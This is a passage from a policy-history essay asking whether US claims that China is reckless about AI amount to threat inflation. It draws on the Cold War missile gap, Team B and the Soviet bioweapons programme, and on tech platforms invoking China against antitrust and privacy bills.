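# Threat inflation about Chinese AI recklessness in US domestic politics

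## What is claimed about China and when a threat counts as inflated

On 21 May 2026 President Donald Trump postponed an executive order on artificial intelligence (AI) hours before the signing ceremony. He told reporters that the United States was "leading China" and that he did not want to do anything to "get in the way of that lead" (Binkley and O'Brien, *Trump says he's calling off widely anticipated order to rein in AI*, 2026). The order laid out a voluntary scheme for sharing new models with the government before release (Semafor, *Trump postpones signing AI and cybersecurity order*, 2026). A new order in early June asked companies for up to 30 days to assess such models (Cameron, *Trump's new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration's stance*, 2026).

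American politicians have raised China in discussions of AI for about ten years. Roll Call's *Winning the AI 'arms race' holds appeal for both parties* recalls a 2016 hearing at which Senator Ted Cruz warned that ceding leadership to China and Russia could have "grave implications for national security". The warnings multiplied after China's State Council published a plan in 2017 to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. They led to the more specific argument that China will develop AI without regard for safety, so American safety rules would only hand it the lead. Technology firms, advocates of military spending and elected politicians have used versions of this argument to oppose regulation and to ask for public money. Foreign policy scholars use the term "threat inflation" for overstating a foreign danger. Whether the term fits here depends on the claim, because some claims about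 China have good evidence behind them.

Most of the dispute concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Lawder (2026) reports in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* that one of them, Mythos, from the US company Anthropic, exposed serious software flaws in the spring of 2026 and led banks to make urgent repairs. Catastrophic AI risk is the much graver possibility that people use such systems to kill on a vast scale, or that humans lose control of the systems. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, consider loss of control a new danger because earlier arms races had no equivalent. They connect it with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs most cognitive tasks at least as well as capable humans, and with the still more capable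 systems that might follow.

### Four claims about China

A capability claim is about what China's AI systems, chips or laboratories can do. Representative Andy Barr, a Kentucky Republican, made one when he told a House hearing that "we are on the precipice of losing the AI race". His evidence was China's construction of coal-fired power plants. Trump's remark in May was also a capability claim, but it made the opposite point. The two men could disagree about the facts and still give much the same advice, because a country can be urged to act either to protect its lead or to avoid falling behind. This suggests that the advice depends less on the capability claim than it seems to.

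Ambition claims concern what China wants. In 2017 Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officers of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and asked for billions of dollars in public funding so that his company could match it. One official later concluded that the story "was just being used as a sales pitch", according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which takes the episode from the New Yorker. China's 2017 state plan supports the weaker claim that the country means to be a world leader in AI. There is much less evidence for the stronger claim that the Chinese state is racing to AGI. Transformer points out that the AI+ Initiative, China's most comprehensive blueprint for AI, does not mention AGI, and that the five-year plan of March 2026 has only a cautious phrase about exploring paths towards it. However, the heads of several Chinese companies, including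 DeepSeek, have said that they want to build AGI.

The non-reciprocity claim is that China would not slow down or accept limits if the United States did. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, relied on it in 2025 after DeepSeek released its R1 model, when he defended Trump's decision to revoke President Biden's AI order by saying the order had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". This distrust is widespread, and Semafor found it even among people who favour talks with Beijing. *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (Thorbecke, 2026) says the "prevailing assumption" is that the two countries cannot cooperate on frontier AI risks.

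The recklessness claim holds that China's government or developers disregard the dangers of advanced AI. It concerns their attitude to risk, meaning how likely they think a catastrophe is, how much they would mind one, and therefore how much danger they will accept for a given gain. Advocates imply the claim more often than they state it. The bluntest wording comes from an opponent, Tse (2025), who runs the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI and summarizes the logic of American policy and technology circles as "China doesn't care about AI safety—so why should we?" Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent came close to making the claim when he wrote that letting any other nation set the global standard was "the real threat to AI safety". That would threaten safety only if the other nation's standard were laxer, which he did not say. In June 2026, according to an article posted by the Office of Senator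 Jim Banks (2026), he called China's overtaking the United States the "biggest risk" of the technology, again without explaining why.

Different evidence bears on each claim.

| Claim | Evidence that bears on it | What that evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Chips, computing power, results of models on shared tests | Whether China would handle a powerful system carelessly |
| Ambition | State plans, spending, goals that laboratories announce | Whether China can reach the goal |
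| Recklessness | Testing rules and their enforcement, delayed releases, safety research | Whether China would accept limits |
| Non-reciprocity | Conduct in negotiations, responses to American restraint | How careful China is at home |

A cautious rival may refuse to slow down. Its government could test every frontier model for months and still turn down a treaty because it could not check American compliance or because a freeze would keep it in second place. Advice published by the Carnegie Endowment (2026) takes roughly this view, holding that binding agreements are probably out of reach for now but that each country can make progress on safety on its own. A reckless rival may be far behind, with too few chips to build anything catastrophic, and might even welcome a joint pause that gave it time to catch up. Bessent told CNBC in May that Beijing wanted to discuss guardrails because the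 United States was ahead, as Lawder reported. If he is right, a narrower lead would make China less willing to negotiate, even if it feared an accident just as much.

This is also why much of the academic criticism does not address the recklessness claim. *Analysing the US-China "AI Cold War" Narrative* (He and Heeks) reviewed 62 academic publications and a selection of policy documents. The critics who allege exaggeration mostly mean that China's capability is exaggerated. They cite, for instance, a count of 61 notable American models against 15 Chinese ones, and a 2024 index of governments' readiness for AI that ranked China 23rd. Those figures are old for this field, but even current ones would not show how much risk a Chinese laboratory is willing to take.

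Arguments against safety rules often depend on the claim that Chinese developers are reckless, even when nobody states it. One such argument is that a testing requirement would delay American developers, Chinese developers would carry on and reach AGI first, and the world would then face a greater risk of an accident. The last step fails if Chinese developers are as careful as the American ones they overtake. The United States would still lose influence and perhaps military advantage, which is a respectable reason to oppose the rule. But someone who opposes it for that reason is giving up some safety for power and has to defend that choice. A speaker who relies on the recklessness claim without stating it avoids having to defend that choice, and is also less likely to be asked for evidence that the claim is true.

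### When a threat counts as inflated

The political scientist Chaim Kaufmann worked out his definition on the Bush administration's case for invading Iraq. Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*, accepts that assessments of threat normally involve some ambiguity and that ordinary conservatism is no offence. Inflation begins with any of four things:

- claims beyond the range that disinterested experts would credit as plausible
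- a consistent pattern of worst-case assertions on questions that have little to do with one another
- double standards in weighing intelligence, in favour of the alarming reading
- circular logic, as when officials took Saddam Hussein's hostile intentions as evidence that he had weapons of mass destruction, and the weapons as evidence of his intentions

The reasoning behind the worst-case pattern is statistical. If five unrelated questions each had an even chance of having an alarming answer, an unbiased analyst would find all five alarming about one time in thirty-two. Someone who believes that China is nearly level with the United States, bent on dominance, careless about danger and unwilling to make any agreement has taken the most alarming view on four questions. That is a reason to check each view separately, but it proves nothing by itself, because the questions are somewhat related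 (a state bent on dominance is presumably less willing to accept limits) and all four answers might be right.

The case for war with Iraq is a close precedent in one respect, because it rested partly on a claim about Saddam Hussein's attitude to risk. The administration portrayed him as an aggressor who would be deterred by almost no danger to himself, although a national intelligence estimate of October 2002 judged him unlikely to start an unprovoked attack with weapons of mass destruction. The analyst Kenneth Pollack, whose book won over many moderates and liberals, called him "one of the most reckless" leaders of modern history, mainly on the basis of seven decisions between 1974 and 1993. Kaufmann reexamined those decisions and found that none gave strong support to the portrait. For example, Pollack wrote that Hussein blundered into a confrontation with Syria in 1976 without weighing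 the risks. According to Kaufmann, the quarrel was over a Syrian dam on the Euphrates, and Iraq got its water back.

Thrall and Cramer (2009), in *American Foreign Policy and The Politics of Fear*, define threat inflation more briefly as an attempt by elites to create concern "beyond the scope and urgency that a disinterested analysis would justify". They admit that several of their own contributors find this definition imperfect. In both definitions, the standard is what someone without a stake would conclude. Threat inflation is therefore presenting a foreign danger as greater, nearer or more certain than disinterested experts would find plausible on the evidence available at the time.

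The outcome is a poor substitute for that last condition. Suppose experts put the chance of an attack at one in ten. A minister who tells the public one in ten has not inflated the threat, even if no attack comes. If he had announced on the same evidence that an attack was certain, he would have inflated the threat even if the attack happened. The AI catastrophe at issue has also not occurred, so a verdict based on results would come too late for anyone deciding on a rule now.

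Some scholars doubt that anyone can apply the test. Realists, who explain foreign policy by states' search for security under uncertainty, argue in Thrall and Cramer's summary that leaders cannot know a rival's intentions and act responsibly when they prepare for the worst. On this view, people mostly cannot know at the time where the limits of the plausible lie, and they draw them afterwards. This objection has some merit, especially for a claim about how much danger a foreign laboratory will tolerate. It is weaker where contrary evidence was already available. Kaufmann found that the information needed to debunk nearly all the claims about Iraq was available before the war, both inside and outside the government.

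A threat can be inflated without anyone lying. A Cato Institute chapter gives the example of warning a beginner on a gentle New Hampshire ski slope about avalanches by telling stories of skiers buried in the Canadian Rockies. The stories may all be true, but they leave out the probability of an avalanche on that slope. Sincere people also tend to misjudge rivals because of what psychologists call the fundamental attribution error, in which people attribute others' conduct to character and their own to circumstances. An American who hears that a Chinese company released a model after little testing may see a careless country, but see competitive pressure when an American company does the same.

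Rosenberg (2025), in *The Promise and Peril of Threat Politics*, uses the term differently, reserving "threat inflation" for knowing exaggeration and calling sincere alarm "threat emphasis". The distinction matters for blame, but she concedes that the two are hard to tell apart without knowing the speaker's intentions. That is a good reason to keep intentions out of the definition and compare the claim with the evidence.

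### Who makes the argument, and who disputes it

An interested party is a speaker who gains or loses depending on what the audience believes. Firms can gain lighter rules, government contracts and investment. The AI Now Institute, which campaigns against the current direction of the industry, calls the idea of an arms race with China "a critical asset for US AI firms" because it brings them state patronage. Fortune (2026) reported that technology figures had lobbied Trump not to sign the May order. Many firms also want preemption, in which federal law would override state AI laws. Their interests differ on export controls, the US limits on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment abroad, especially to China. Anthropic has asked for tighter controls and warned that China could overtake the United States. Nvidia, which sells the chips, calls the controls "misguided".

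Defence advocates (contractors, military officials and the research institutes close to them) stand to gain budgets and contracts. The Cato Institute chapter explains that they are influential because the benefits of a policy against a threat go to a few organisations, which have strong reason to study and promote it, while each taxpayer bears a cost too small to justify the time needed to study it.

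Inflating threats appeals to politicians partly because it protects them. Rosenberg argues that voters usually punish a leader more for underestimating a danger than for overestimating it. A foreign threat can also help pass measures only loosely related to it, as when the Eisenhower administration used the Soviet satellite Sputnik to pass a large education bill. Both parties now use the race with China in a similar way. In Roll Call's survey of Congress, Barr used it to argue for coal, his fellow Republican Brett Guthrie for faster permits, and the Democrat Gregory Meeks for stricter chip controls. Blake Moore, a Republican from Utah, worried that the phrase had become "commonplace" and asked what strategies were behind it. Joe Khawam, a former State Department lawyer, told Roll Call that the competition is real but that people use it "to unlock" policies, including preemption and export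 controls, that need to be judged on their own merits.

The argument could still be true. A contractor can be right about China, and Transformer acknowledges that some advocates are sincere and have legitimate concerns.

The critics have interests too. Tse's business is AI safety in China, and it gains standing when Americans take Chinese safety work seriously. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, a foundation concerned with global catastrophic risks. The foundation has close links with Anthropic and gave OpenAI $30 million under its former name, Open Philanthropy. Nvidia sells more chips if Washington is less afraid of China having them. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) reports that when the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for slower development in September 2026, Trump and his allies dismissed their concerns as overblown or self-serving.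 The suspicion of self-interest is not absurd, since a slower race may suit a company that is already ahead. Few experts on Chinese AI are wholly disinterested, so a published regulation or a test result that anyone can repeat is better evidence than the assurance of whoever cites it.

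## The missile gap, Team B and the Soviet bioweapons programme

For most of the Cold War, Americans had to guess what weapons the Soviet Union had and how much risk its leaders would take. Historians can now check some of those guesses against satellite photographs, defectors' accounts and the testimony of retired Soviet officials. The alarm about missile numbers in the late 1950s was badly wrong. The claim that Soviet leaders expected to win a nuclear war was also mostly wrong, though it took about twenty years to find that out. However, people who suspected Moscow of breaking the ban on germ weapons were right.

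### The missile gap, 1957 to 1961

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that can carry a nuclear warhead between continents. In October the same type of rocket put the Sputnik satellite into orbit. In November the Gaither committee, a group of outside experts named after its first chairman, H. Rowan Gaither of the Ford Foundation, reported to President Eisenhower. He had asked for advice on fallout shelters, but the committee also warned that by 1959 the American bomber force might be almost completely vulnerable to Soviet missiles, and it recommended about $44 billion of extra spending over five years. Paul Nitze, a former State Department official, did much of the drafting. The report was secret, but the Washington Post described its contents before the end of the year.

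US intelligence agencies had not seen a Soviet ICBM ready for use. They knew of some test flights, and they estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build if the leadership made them a priority. In August 1958 they expected the Soviet Union to have its first few missiles in 1959, 100 about a year later, and 500 within two or three years of the first. American U-2 spy planes flew over the Soviet Union until May 1960 and found few, if any, missile bases. But they had photographed only part of the country, so the missiles could have been somewhere else. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the overestimate by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages.

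The Air Force, which flew the bombers and would operate most of the missiles that a gap would justify, gave the highest estimates of Soviet missile numbers. The Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. Senator Stuart Symington, who had been Truman's Secretary of the Air Force, and other Democrats in Congress took up the higher estimates. John F. Kennedy warned of the gap in a Senate speech in August 1958 and used it in his 1960 presidential campaign against Eisenhower's vice-president, Richard Nixon. Eisenhower doubted that the gap existed but would not reveal the secret photography behind his doubts.

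US intelligence agencies set out their joint view in National Intelligence Estimates, which included dissents where they disagreed. Their forecasts of how many missiles the Soviets would have in 1961 fell as the year approached.

| Date | Soviet ICBMs or launchers in 1961 |
|---|---|
| August 1958, projection | 500 by 1961 or 1962 |
| February 1960, projection | 140 to 200 |
| August 1960, projection | Army and Navy 50, CIA 150, Air Force 200 |
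| June 1961, estimate | 50 to 100, with the Air Force at 120 or more |
| September 1961, after satellite coverage | 10 to 25, with the Air Force at about 50 |
| Historians' later count | About 4 |

Satellite photographs disproved the missile gap. The first film from the Corona reconnaissance programme came back in August 1960 and covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights together. By September 1961 analysts had pictures of most of the areas where they expected missile bases, and had found very few. The first Soviet ICBM was too big and too slow to fuel for the Soviets to deploy many, and they were waiting for a better one, while the United States already had dozens of ICBMs.

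Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, told reporters in February 1961 that he could find no missile gap, and the White House disowned the remark. The American build-up continued after the supposed gap had disappeared, and eventually included 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

The first projection was pessimistic but defensible on the evidence available in 1958, since the Soviet Union had tested an ICBM first and nobody had photographs to check the projection against. The Air Force's figure of September 1961 is much harder to defend, because its analysts had seen the same photographs as everyone else and still arrived at a number two to five times as high.

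### Team B, 1976

Fifteen years later the agencies faced the opposite complaint. The President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a group of outside advisers, believed that their estimates understated the progress of Soviet strategic weapons. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (1978) reported in *The National Intelligence Estimates A-B Team Episode Concerning Soviet Strategic Capability* that William Colby, the Director of Central Intelligence, put the board off in 1975, but that his successor, George Bush, agreed in 1976 to let outsiders examine the secret data and write a competing assessment. Two panels dealt with technical questions, and the committee thought their work constructive. A third, which became famous as Team B, dealt with Soviet objectives and was led by Richard Pipes, a Harvard historian of Russia. According to a CIA memorandum, *First Meeting of Team B on Soviet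 Strategic Policies and Objectives* (1976), Pipes hoped to recruit Nitze, who became one of the panel's advisers.

Team B's members acknowledged in their report, *Soviet Strategic Objectives* (1976), that the organisers had deliberately picked people with "a more somber view" of the Soviet threat than the intelligence agencies held. They had twelve weeks to do the work. Their central finding was that the Soviet leadership "seems to have concluded that nuclear war could be fought and won". They added that if Moscow could not achieve outright superiority, it would seek enough of an advantage to be less deterred than Washington from using nuclear weapons first.

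This is a claim about attitude to risk, because a leader who expects to win a nuclear war has less reason to avoid one. It does not follow from the number of missiles, which American satellites could by then count fairly well.

Team B mainly accused the agencies of "mirror-imaging", or assuming that Soviet leaders thought as Americans would in their place. It also said they relied on what technical devices could measure and neglected what Soviet officers wrote about strategy. The criticism had some merit. *The B Team Report on Soviet Objectives*, a commentary in the CIA's files, calls the charge of consistent underestimation "far too simplistic" but concedes that the agencies put too little effort into understanding Soviet motives.

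The weakness was in how Team B handled missing or contrary evidence. Soviet leaders had usually been careful not to provoke the United States. Team B attributed this "less to an inherent prudence than to a realistic assessment" of the balance of forces, and expected bolder behaviour once the balance shifted in Moscow's favour. On that reading, even a reckless Soviet Union would act cautiously while it was weaker, so its caution could not count against the claim. In the chapter on anti-submarine warfare, the panel found no sign that the Soviet Union had deployed a way of detecting submarines other than by sound. It thought this hard to understand, and suggested that such systems might already be in operation.

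The panel also held the agencies to a stricter standard of evidence than it applied to itself. It criticised them for assuming, without giving evidence, that Moscow regarded superiority as unrealistic. But it based its own belief that Soviet leaders were set on a war-winning capability on their doctrine and the size of their weapons programmes, neither of which showed what those leaders expected to happen in a war. Kaufmann lists this kind of double standard among the signs of threat inflation.

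Team B did make a testable forecast when it said the Soviet threat might peak between 1980 and 1983.

### What Soviet officials said afterwards

*Soviet Intentions 1965-1985* (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, 1995), a study produced for the Pentagon contractor BDM, compared American beliefs with the recollections of people who had worked on Soviet nuclear policy. It drew on interviews with generals, weapons designers and Communist Party officials. The study reached the public only when Burr and Savranskaya (2009) posted it online in *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*.

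Hines's thesis, *Soviet Strategic Intentions 1965-1985* (1995), describes Soviet leaders as frightened of nuclear war. In June 1968 the head of the country's leading missile institute showed the Defence Ministry's scientific council that the Soviet Union could not win such a war, even by striking first. At an exercise in 1972, officers told Leonid Brezhnev, the party leader, that a simulated American attack had killed 80 million Soviet citizens and destroyed 85 per cent of industry. They then handed him a button and asked him to order retaliation. General Andrian Danilevich, who was there, remembered Brezhnev turning pale and asking several times whether this was definitely an exercise. Danilevich said the political leaders never took part in another nuclear exercise.

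The doctrine of victory that Team B described did exist. Vitalii Tsygichko, who modelled nuclear war for Soviet military intelligence, told Hines that ideology required an official belief that the Soviet Union could win. To keep up morale, officials suppressed the 1972 findings, and later models assumed that some warheads would miss or fail to explode, which made the results look more bearable. An American who read Soviet military writing carefully would therefore have found confident talk of victory, but would have been wrong to assume that the men who would have to give the order believed it.

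Analysts also misread the Soviet arsenal. The Soviet Union built far more missiles than deterrence seemed to need, in up to a dozen types at once, and many analysts thought it was preparing to fight a long war. According to Hines's witnesses, much of the surplus came from an arms industry that the armed forces could not control. A factory director once asked Dmitri Ustinov, the defence minister, to take a few dozen extra missiles. Ustinov asked what he was supposed to do with them, but took them after the director replied, "how will we feed the workers?"

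Team B was right about several things. Soviet leaders did want superiority, and they never accepted that both countries should remain vulnerable to each other. The panel also denied that Soviet programmes were mainly a reaction to American ones. Hines's evidence on the quantity of weapons supports this, although the cause was factory politics rather than the strategic plan Team B had seen. Andrei Grechko, Ustinov's predecessor, did lead a faction that favoured striking first, but he lost the main argument in 1969, when the leadership adopted a doctrine of surviving an attack and retaliating. By Hines's account, the Soviet Union gained some degree of nuclear superiority in the early 1980s, when Team B had expected the threat to peak. Its leaders felt no safer, because they thought the United States was preparing a first strike.

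This evidence has limits. Retired officials have reason to remember themselves as prudent, and generals have reason to blame industrialists. Hines tried repeatedly to get access to the relevant archives for the years after 1960 but failed. His witnesses contradicted each other about the "Dead Hand", a system meant to launch missiles automatically if an attack killed the leadership. Some told him it was in service, and others that the military had rejected it as too dangerous. Andrew Marshall, the Pentagon official who had commissioned the BDM study, was not persuaded that industry had set the size of the arsenal. But the witnesses mostly agree about the fear of nuclear war, and lectures from the Soviet General Staff academy, which an Afghan officer copied out in the 1970s, show the same lack of confidence in victory.

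### Who gained from Team B

The Senate committee declined to judge which side had been right about the Soviet Union. It found that the choice of panel members had "predetermined" the result, and it recommended that outside reviews continue, with a broader range of people. In a separate statement, Senator Gary Hart, a Democrat, called the exercise camouflage for a political effort to make the official estimate bleaker. He thought that leaks of its conclusions served to justify new weapons. Several prominent members of the panel, including Nitze and Pipes, later joined the Reagan administration. *Team B*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, asks whether the panel contributed to the military build-up of the 1980s. Its influence is hard to establish because the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and many other factors also encouraged the build-up.

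Hines suggests that some American strategists had a less obvious motive. They wanted the United States to prepare to fight and survive a nuclear war, but this was awkward to advocate in public, so it was easier to argue that the Soviet Union was already doing it. One senior strategist admitted to Hines that he and others had used the picture of hard-headed Soviet planners to put pressure on colleagues who relied on deterrence alone. Hines thought almost every point of Soviet doctrine in Team B's summary could be read as a recommendation for American planners.

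He openly acknowledged his own part in this kind of distortion. As an analyst in the early 1980s, he disputed the view that Soviet commanders would use nuclear weapons almost casually by stressing how well they were preparing to fight without them. He later found people quoting him as evidence that Moscow was planning to start a conventional war in Europe, which he did not believe.

Team B's view that Soviet doctrine treated a nuclear war as winnable was not absurd at the time. The same view appeared in the official estimate of December 1976, and the armed services' intelligence branches thought the Soviet Union believed it could attain the capability to survive such a war and dominate afterwards. But most specialists thought that Soviet leaders had no wish to start one, and Hines judged that the available data should have led analysts at least to admit uncertainty. Team B erred mainly by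 being too confident in the most alarming interpretation. The National Institute for Public Policy's *From the Archives* (2025) reprints parts of Team B's report and maintains that some of the failings Team B identified still affect American assessments of adversaries.

### The Soviet bioweapons programme

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germ weapons. The United States had renounced its own in 1969. The Soviet Union signed the treaty and was one of its three depositaries, alongside the United States and Britain, but within about two years it was secretly expanding its weapons programme. Much of the new work took place inside Biopreparat, which presented itself as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme as a whole eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on anthrax, plague, smallpox and other diseases.

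The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors. In April 1979 anthrax killed more than sixty people in Sverdlovsk, a Soviet city with a military biological laboratory. When the United States asked for an explanation the following year, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence analysts suspected a leak from the laboratory, but some respected scientists outside the government found the meat story plausible, notably Matthew Meselson of Harvard, who had helped persuade Nixon to give up germ weapons.

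The suspicious analysts were right. Vladimir Pasechnik, who had directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described a programme much larger than Western governments had supposed. In 1992 President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military had caused the outbreak. Meselson then led a team to Sverdlovsk and helped show that his earlier view was wrong. In 1994 the team reported that most victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

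The hawks who pressed the Sverdlovsk charge hardest also had a stake in it, since a proven violation strengthened their case against arms control in general. They were less reliable on other charges. In 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig accused the Soviet Union and its allies of using toxin weapons in Southeast Asia, based partly on yellow spots found on leaves. Meselson and others showed that the spots were largely bee droppings, and the charge has had little scientific support since.

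The Soviet bioweapons programme is the most uncomfortable of the three cases for the argument about China. It directly supports a claim of non-reciprocity, because the United States gave up its biological weapons while the Soviet Union signed a promise to do the same and built more. It also bears on recklessness, because a government that made anthrax for weapons in a large city was accepting a danger to its own people. Ken Alibek, a deputy head of Biopreparat who moved to the United States in 1992, attributed the anthrax leak to workers who had removed a clogged air filter and not replaced it. Yet the same leadership shrank from nuclear war, so how much risk it would take depended on the weapon, and probably on which institution controlled it.

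Soviet suspicion of the United States also helped keep the programme going. Alibek wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. He visited former American weapons sites with a Soviet delegation in December 1991 and became convinced that the Americans were not cheating.

### What carries over to AI

Critics of the China argument like to compare it to the missile gap. Even for claims about capabilities, the comparison fits only loosely. Outsiders can count chips and data centres much as analysts counted missiles, but Rendall and colleagues observe that AI "escapes easy counting, unlike planes or missiles" and that the available measurements of its capabilities are often imprecise. Satellite images can show a data centre but not which model is running inside it. Developers can also copy a finished model in secret, which nobody could do with an ICBM.

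Team B is a closer precedent than the missile gap for the claim that China is reckless about AI. Satellite photographs settled the missile gap in a little over a year, but they could not show what Brezhnev thought about nuclear war, and the same conduct can fit several attitudes. The best evidence came from Soviets themselves, and only after the Soviet Union had collapsed. People deciding on AI rules now cannot wait for that kind of evidence, but they can notice whether an advocate's argument rules out any evidence of Chinese caution, for example by attributing every Chinese safety measure to weakness or propaganda.

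Soviet leaders were less willing to fight a nuclear war than their military doctrine suggested, but they also kept developing germ weapons after signing the treaty that banned them. Chinese officials' boasts about winning in AI may therefore be as poor a guide to what China will do as their pledges about safety. A single national "attitude" may also explain little, since the Soviet Union built some of the missiles that alarmed American analysts because a factory needed orders.

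Chinese AI is much easier for outsiders to study than Soviet weapons were. The Soviet Union hid its missile designs and denied that its germ weapons existed. Chinese companies publish technical papers and have released many of their models for anyone to download, so foreign researchers can test how those models respond to dangerous requests. That evidence covers only what the companies choose to release. An unreleased model or a secret state project would be roughly as hard to assess as Biopreparat, whose laboratories looked like civilian ones until an accident and a defector exposed them.

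## How technology platforms used China against antitrust and privacy law, 2018 to 2022

Facebook was citing competition with China as a reason for lighter regulation more than four years before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The debate then was about privacy and market power rather than catastrophic accidents, but the reasoning was much the same as in the later argument about AI safety: American companies would lose to Chinese ones that supposedly faced no such restrictions.

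### Facebook before Congress

On 10 April 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, testified to the Senate about Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had obtained the data of up to 87 million Facebook users. Senator Orrin Hatch asked him which changes in the law would help and which would not. According to the U.S. Senate record of the hearing, Zuckerberg endorsed simpler privacy notices and user control over data. He also said companies should obtain "special consent" for face recognition, but that American firms still had to be able to innovate "or else we are going to fall behind Chinese competitors" and others with different rules.

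Zuckerberg accepted a consent requirement in the same sentence as this remark. A few minutes later, he told Senator Maria Cantwell that Facebook would apply the European Union's new controls on face recognition worldwide, whatever Congress decided. Critics have since made the remark sound harsher than it was. Transformer presents it as a warning against restricting face recognition, and the AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023) treats it as an objection to requiring consent.

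He named no bill. That same day, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced the CONSENT Act, which would have required companies to get users' consent before using their sensitive data. It died in committee, as most privacy bills of the period did, and nothing suggests that China was the reason. The most direct threat to Facebook was a 2008 Illinois law that requires companies to get written consent before collecting scans of people's faces. The law survived, and Facebook paid $650 million to settle a lawsuit under it. In November 2021, the company announced that it was shutting down its face recognition system.

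During a break in the hearing, an Associated Press photographer took a picture of Zuckerberg's notes. Bloomberg Law's *How Zuckerberg Planned to Rebut Questions About Facebook Breakup* (2018) quotes his prepared answer, that US technology companies were a "key asset for America" and that a break-up "strengthens Chinese companies". Quartz's *Zuckerberg's talking points* called the line "somewhat unexpected". Zuckerberg did not use it when Senator Dan Sullivan asked about breaking up large companies, and replied only that he did not think all regulation was bad. But when Sullivan asked whether Facebook was too powerful, Zuckerberg called Chinese companies "a real strategic and competitive threat", according to the transcript in the Office of Senator Dan Sullivan's *Senator Sullivan* (2018).

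Facebook's executives soon made the argument openly. Firstpost reported that Zuckerberg said breaking up Facebook would let Chinese firms in. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, the company's chief operating officer, said Americans were also worried about the power of Chinese companies, and that "these companies are not going to be broken up".

The threat of antitrust action was more immediate by July 2020, when a House subcommittee investigating the market power of Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google called in their chief executives, though it had no bill before it yet. Zuckerberg (2020), in *Testimony of Mark Zuckerberg*, wrote that China was building an internet "focused on very different ideas" and exporting it, and asked Congress to keep American values in mind when it considered antitrust law. In his spoken statement (Rev, 2020), he added that almost half of the top technology companies were now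 Chinese, whereas the vast majority had been American ten years earlier. Fortune (2020) interpreted the four executives as arguing that their companies had to stay large to fend off China, and in BNN Bloomberg's view Zuckerberg had turned antitrust into a geopolitical issue.

Zuckerberg did not explain in his testimony how breaking up Facebook would help China. Even if China had strong technology companies and exported its own version of the internet, it would not necessarily gain from a break-up. The most likely break-up would have separated Instagram and WhatsApp from the parent company, leaving three American companies instead of one. Zuckerberg needed to show that the three would compete less well abroad. Their smaller scale might have been a reason, since he told the subcommittee that Facebook spent around $10 billion a year on research and development, but he did not connect that figure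 to China.

The subcommittee was not persuaded, and in October 2020 its Democratic majority recommended legislation to break up dominant platforms. That December, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued Facebook to undo its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. A judge ruled for the company in November 2025, partly on ordinary market evidence that TikTok, which then had a Chinese owner, competed with it for users' time.

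Facebook's dealings with China were friendlier than its testimony suggested. Zuckerberg jogged through Tiananmen Square in 2016, when he was courting the Chinese government. China continued to block Facebook, but Fortune (2021) cited analysts' estimates that the company earned $5 billion a year from advertisers based there. Chinese government offices also bought advertisements to reach audiences abroad. This suggests that Facebook did not regard China as an enemy in its own business, though it does not make Zuckerberg's claims about Chinese competitors false.

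### The American Edge Project and the officials' letter

Facebook helped to start the American Edge Project, a nonprofit advocacy group, in December 2019. The Washington Post reported the company's role in May 2020. According to the newspaper's later account of the group's tax filings, Facebook was its only donor at first and gave it $4 million. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, an opinion piece, puts Meta's total spending on the group at more than $85 million but gives no dates, so it is unclear how much of that came before 2022. (Facebook renamed itself Meta in October 2021.)

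The group presented itself as a coalition for American innovation. It paid for advertisements, commissioned studies, placed opinion articles in regional newspapers, and recruited former politicians and security officials as advisers. It argued that new restrictions on American technology companies would help China overtake them. In 2025 it made the same argument in advertisements about AI.

In 2021, technology platforms used the China argument mainly against a group of House antitrust bills. The House Judiciary Committee approved them that June. In September, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade association whose members included Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, published a paper arguing that the bills would endanger national security. The AI Now Institute summarizes the paper's objections to four of the bills.

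| Bill | Purpose | CCIA's security objection |
|---|---|---|
| American Innovation and Choice Online Act | Stop dominant platforms favouring their own products | Would make it harder to resist malicious activity |
| ACCESS Act | Let users move their data and make services work together | Could force companies to share data with foreign entities |
| Platform Competition and Opportunity Act | Stop dominant platforms buying up competitors | Would restrict American mergers but not those of foreign rivals |
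| Ending Platform Monopolies Act | Make platforms give up businesses that create conflicts of interest | Would put American firms at a disadvantage to foreign ones |

Some of these objections had merit. The House bills covered only companies with sales or a market value of at least $600 billion, so they would have missed TikTok's owner, ByteDance, even though TikTok had far more than the required number of American users. A carelessly drafted duty to share data could also help a hostile government. Congress could have fixed both problems by lowering the size threshold and barring companies under Chinese control from receiving the data, so neither was a reason to leave the platforms alone.

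On 15 September 2021 twelve former national security officials sent House leaders a letter about the antitrust bills. They included Dan Coats, Trump's former Director of National Intelligence, and Leon Panetta, who ran the CIA and the Pentagon under Obama. They claimed that the bills would help foreign competitors displace American technology firms and might give Beijing sensitive American data. They asked the House to wait until its national security committees had reviewed the proposals.

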